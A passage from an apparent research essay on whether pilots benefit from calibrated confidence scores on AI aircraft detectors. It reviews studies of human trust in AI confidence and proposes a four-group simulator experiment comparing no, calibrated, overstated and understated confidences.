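Pilots are probably no better than Li and colleagues' participants at noticing miscalibration. Ten practice photos are far too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%, even with feedback. If only 70% of detections labelled 80% were real, a pilot would need to check about 80 of them to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. One pilot might encounter haze many times before checking that many detections in it. Developers and operators therefore have to pool recordings from many flights to find miscalibration.

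Pilots will probably also rely more on a detector that overstates its confidence and less on one that understates it. In the icing and diversion studies, pilots responded to the displayed reliability or probability, and there is some evidence that other experts do too. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI that was about 80% accurate. When its confidence was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence score.

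Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that clinicians relied too much on the AI when it showed high confidence, and that this lowered their accuracy, but the evidence is doubtful. They report a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy at high confidence as significant, and an 8.7-point drop at low confidence as far from significant. The two p-values may have been swapped. If so, the significant drop belongs to the low-confidence images, which may have been harder to diagnose. The study also didn't compare calibrated with miscalibrated confidences.

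The effects on accuracy are much less likely to carry over. In the income task, participants had to wait ten seconds before submitting each prediction, which may be all the time a pilot has to avoid a collision. In the income and city-photo tasks, people formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, whereas a pilot often sees the marker first and then searches for the aircraft. In traffic detection, a missed object is also far worse than a false alarm, and none of these tasks had that imbalance.

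Training could reduce some of the distortions. The γ of 0.71 comes from a general survey, and a crew following a procedure such as "turn above 0.5" has little room to weigh the probability differently. But training may not fully solve the problem of changing conditions. Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory describe evidence in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that trust can lag well behind changes in a system's reliability. A pilot who has spent an hour in clear air may respond too slowly when the confidences drop in haze, even if they are all accurate.

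Marusich and colleagues also describe ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In one experiment they cite, people missed fewer targets when a detection aid appeared only after they had searched the image themselves. This could suit a drone operator reviewing recorded images, but in a cockpit, delaying the aid would use up warning time.

Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice in high-risk decisions and found none that formally analysed calibration. In one of the six, people relied on the AI only a little less after it made errors, although their reported trust fell more.

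### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here tested pilots with an image detector whose confidences were calibrated for some and miscalibrated for others. A simulator study could do this with four groups who see exactly the same tracks:

- **No confidence:** the display shows only the tracks.
- **Calibrated:** a share p of the tracks shown at p are real, at every level and in each weather condition.
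- **Overstated:** the display multiplies the calibrated odds by 3.5, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6.
- **Understated:** it divides them by 3.5, so that 0.6 becomes 0.3.

Multiplying or dividing all the odds by the same number keeps the tracks in the same order, so any difference between the last three groups must come from calibration. The factor of 3.5 moves tracks across the point where turning becomes better than looking, which was about 0.49 in the earlier example.

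The detector should also make realistic errors, including false alarms that last for many seconds. As in the vigilance test suggested earlier, some aircraft should never appear on the display, and the pilots should fly long, quiet stretches between encounters. They should get only the feedback they would get in the air.

The main results would be how many conflicts pilots avoid, how many needless turns they make, and how many of the undisplayed aircraft they find. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) usefully separates the errors into over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that leads to a wrong decision, and under-reliance, the share of correct advice that leads to a wrong decision. It also measures how well people's own confidence is calibrated. If pilots stated how sure they were after each look, researchers could check for reversals like the one between 0.6 and 0.8.

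The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose pilots respond too late in 10% of encounters when confidences are overstated and in 5% when they are calibrated. Researchers would need about 430 encounters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 encounters per pilot, each group would need about 22 pilots, or somewhat more because one pilot's responses tend to be similar. McGuirl and Sarter's study had 15 pilots per group.

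If pilots shown calibrated confidences avoided more conflicts than pilots shown none, but no more than pilots shown overstated ones, then seeing a confidence would help pilots even when it was wrong. The tracker and the safety analyst would still need calibrated confidences, but the argument that pilots need them would be much weaker.
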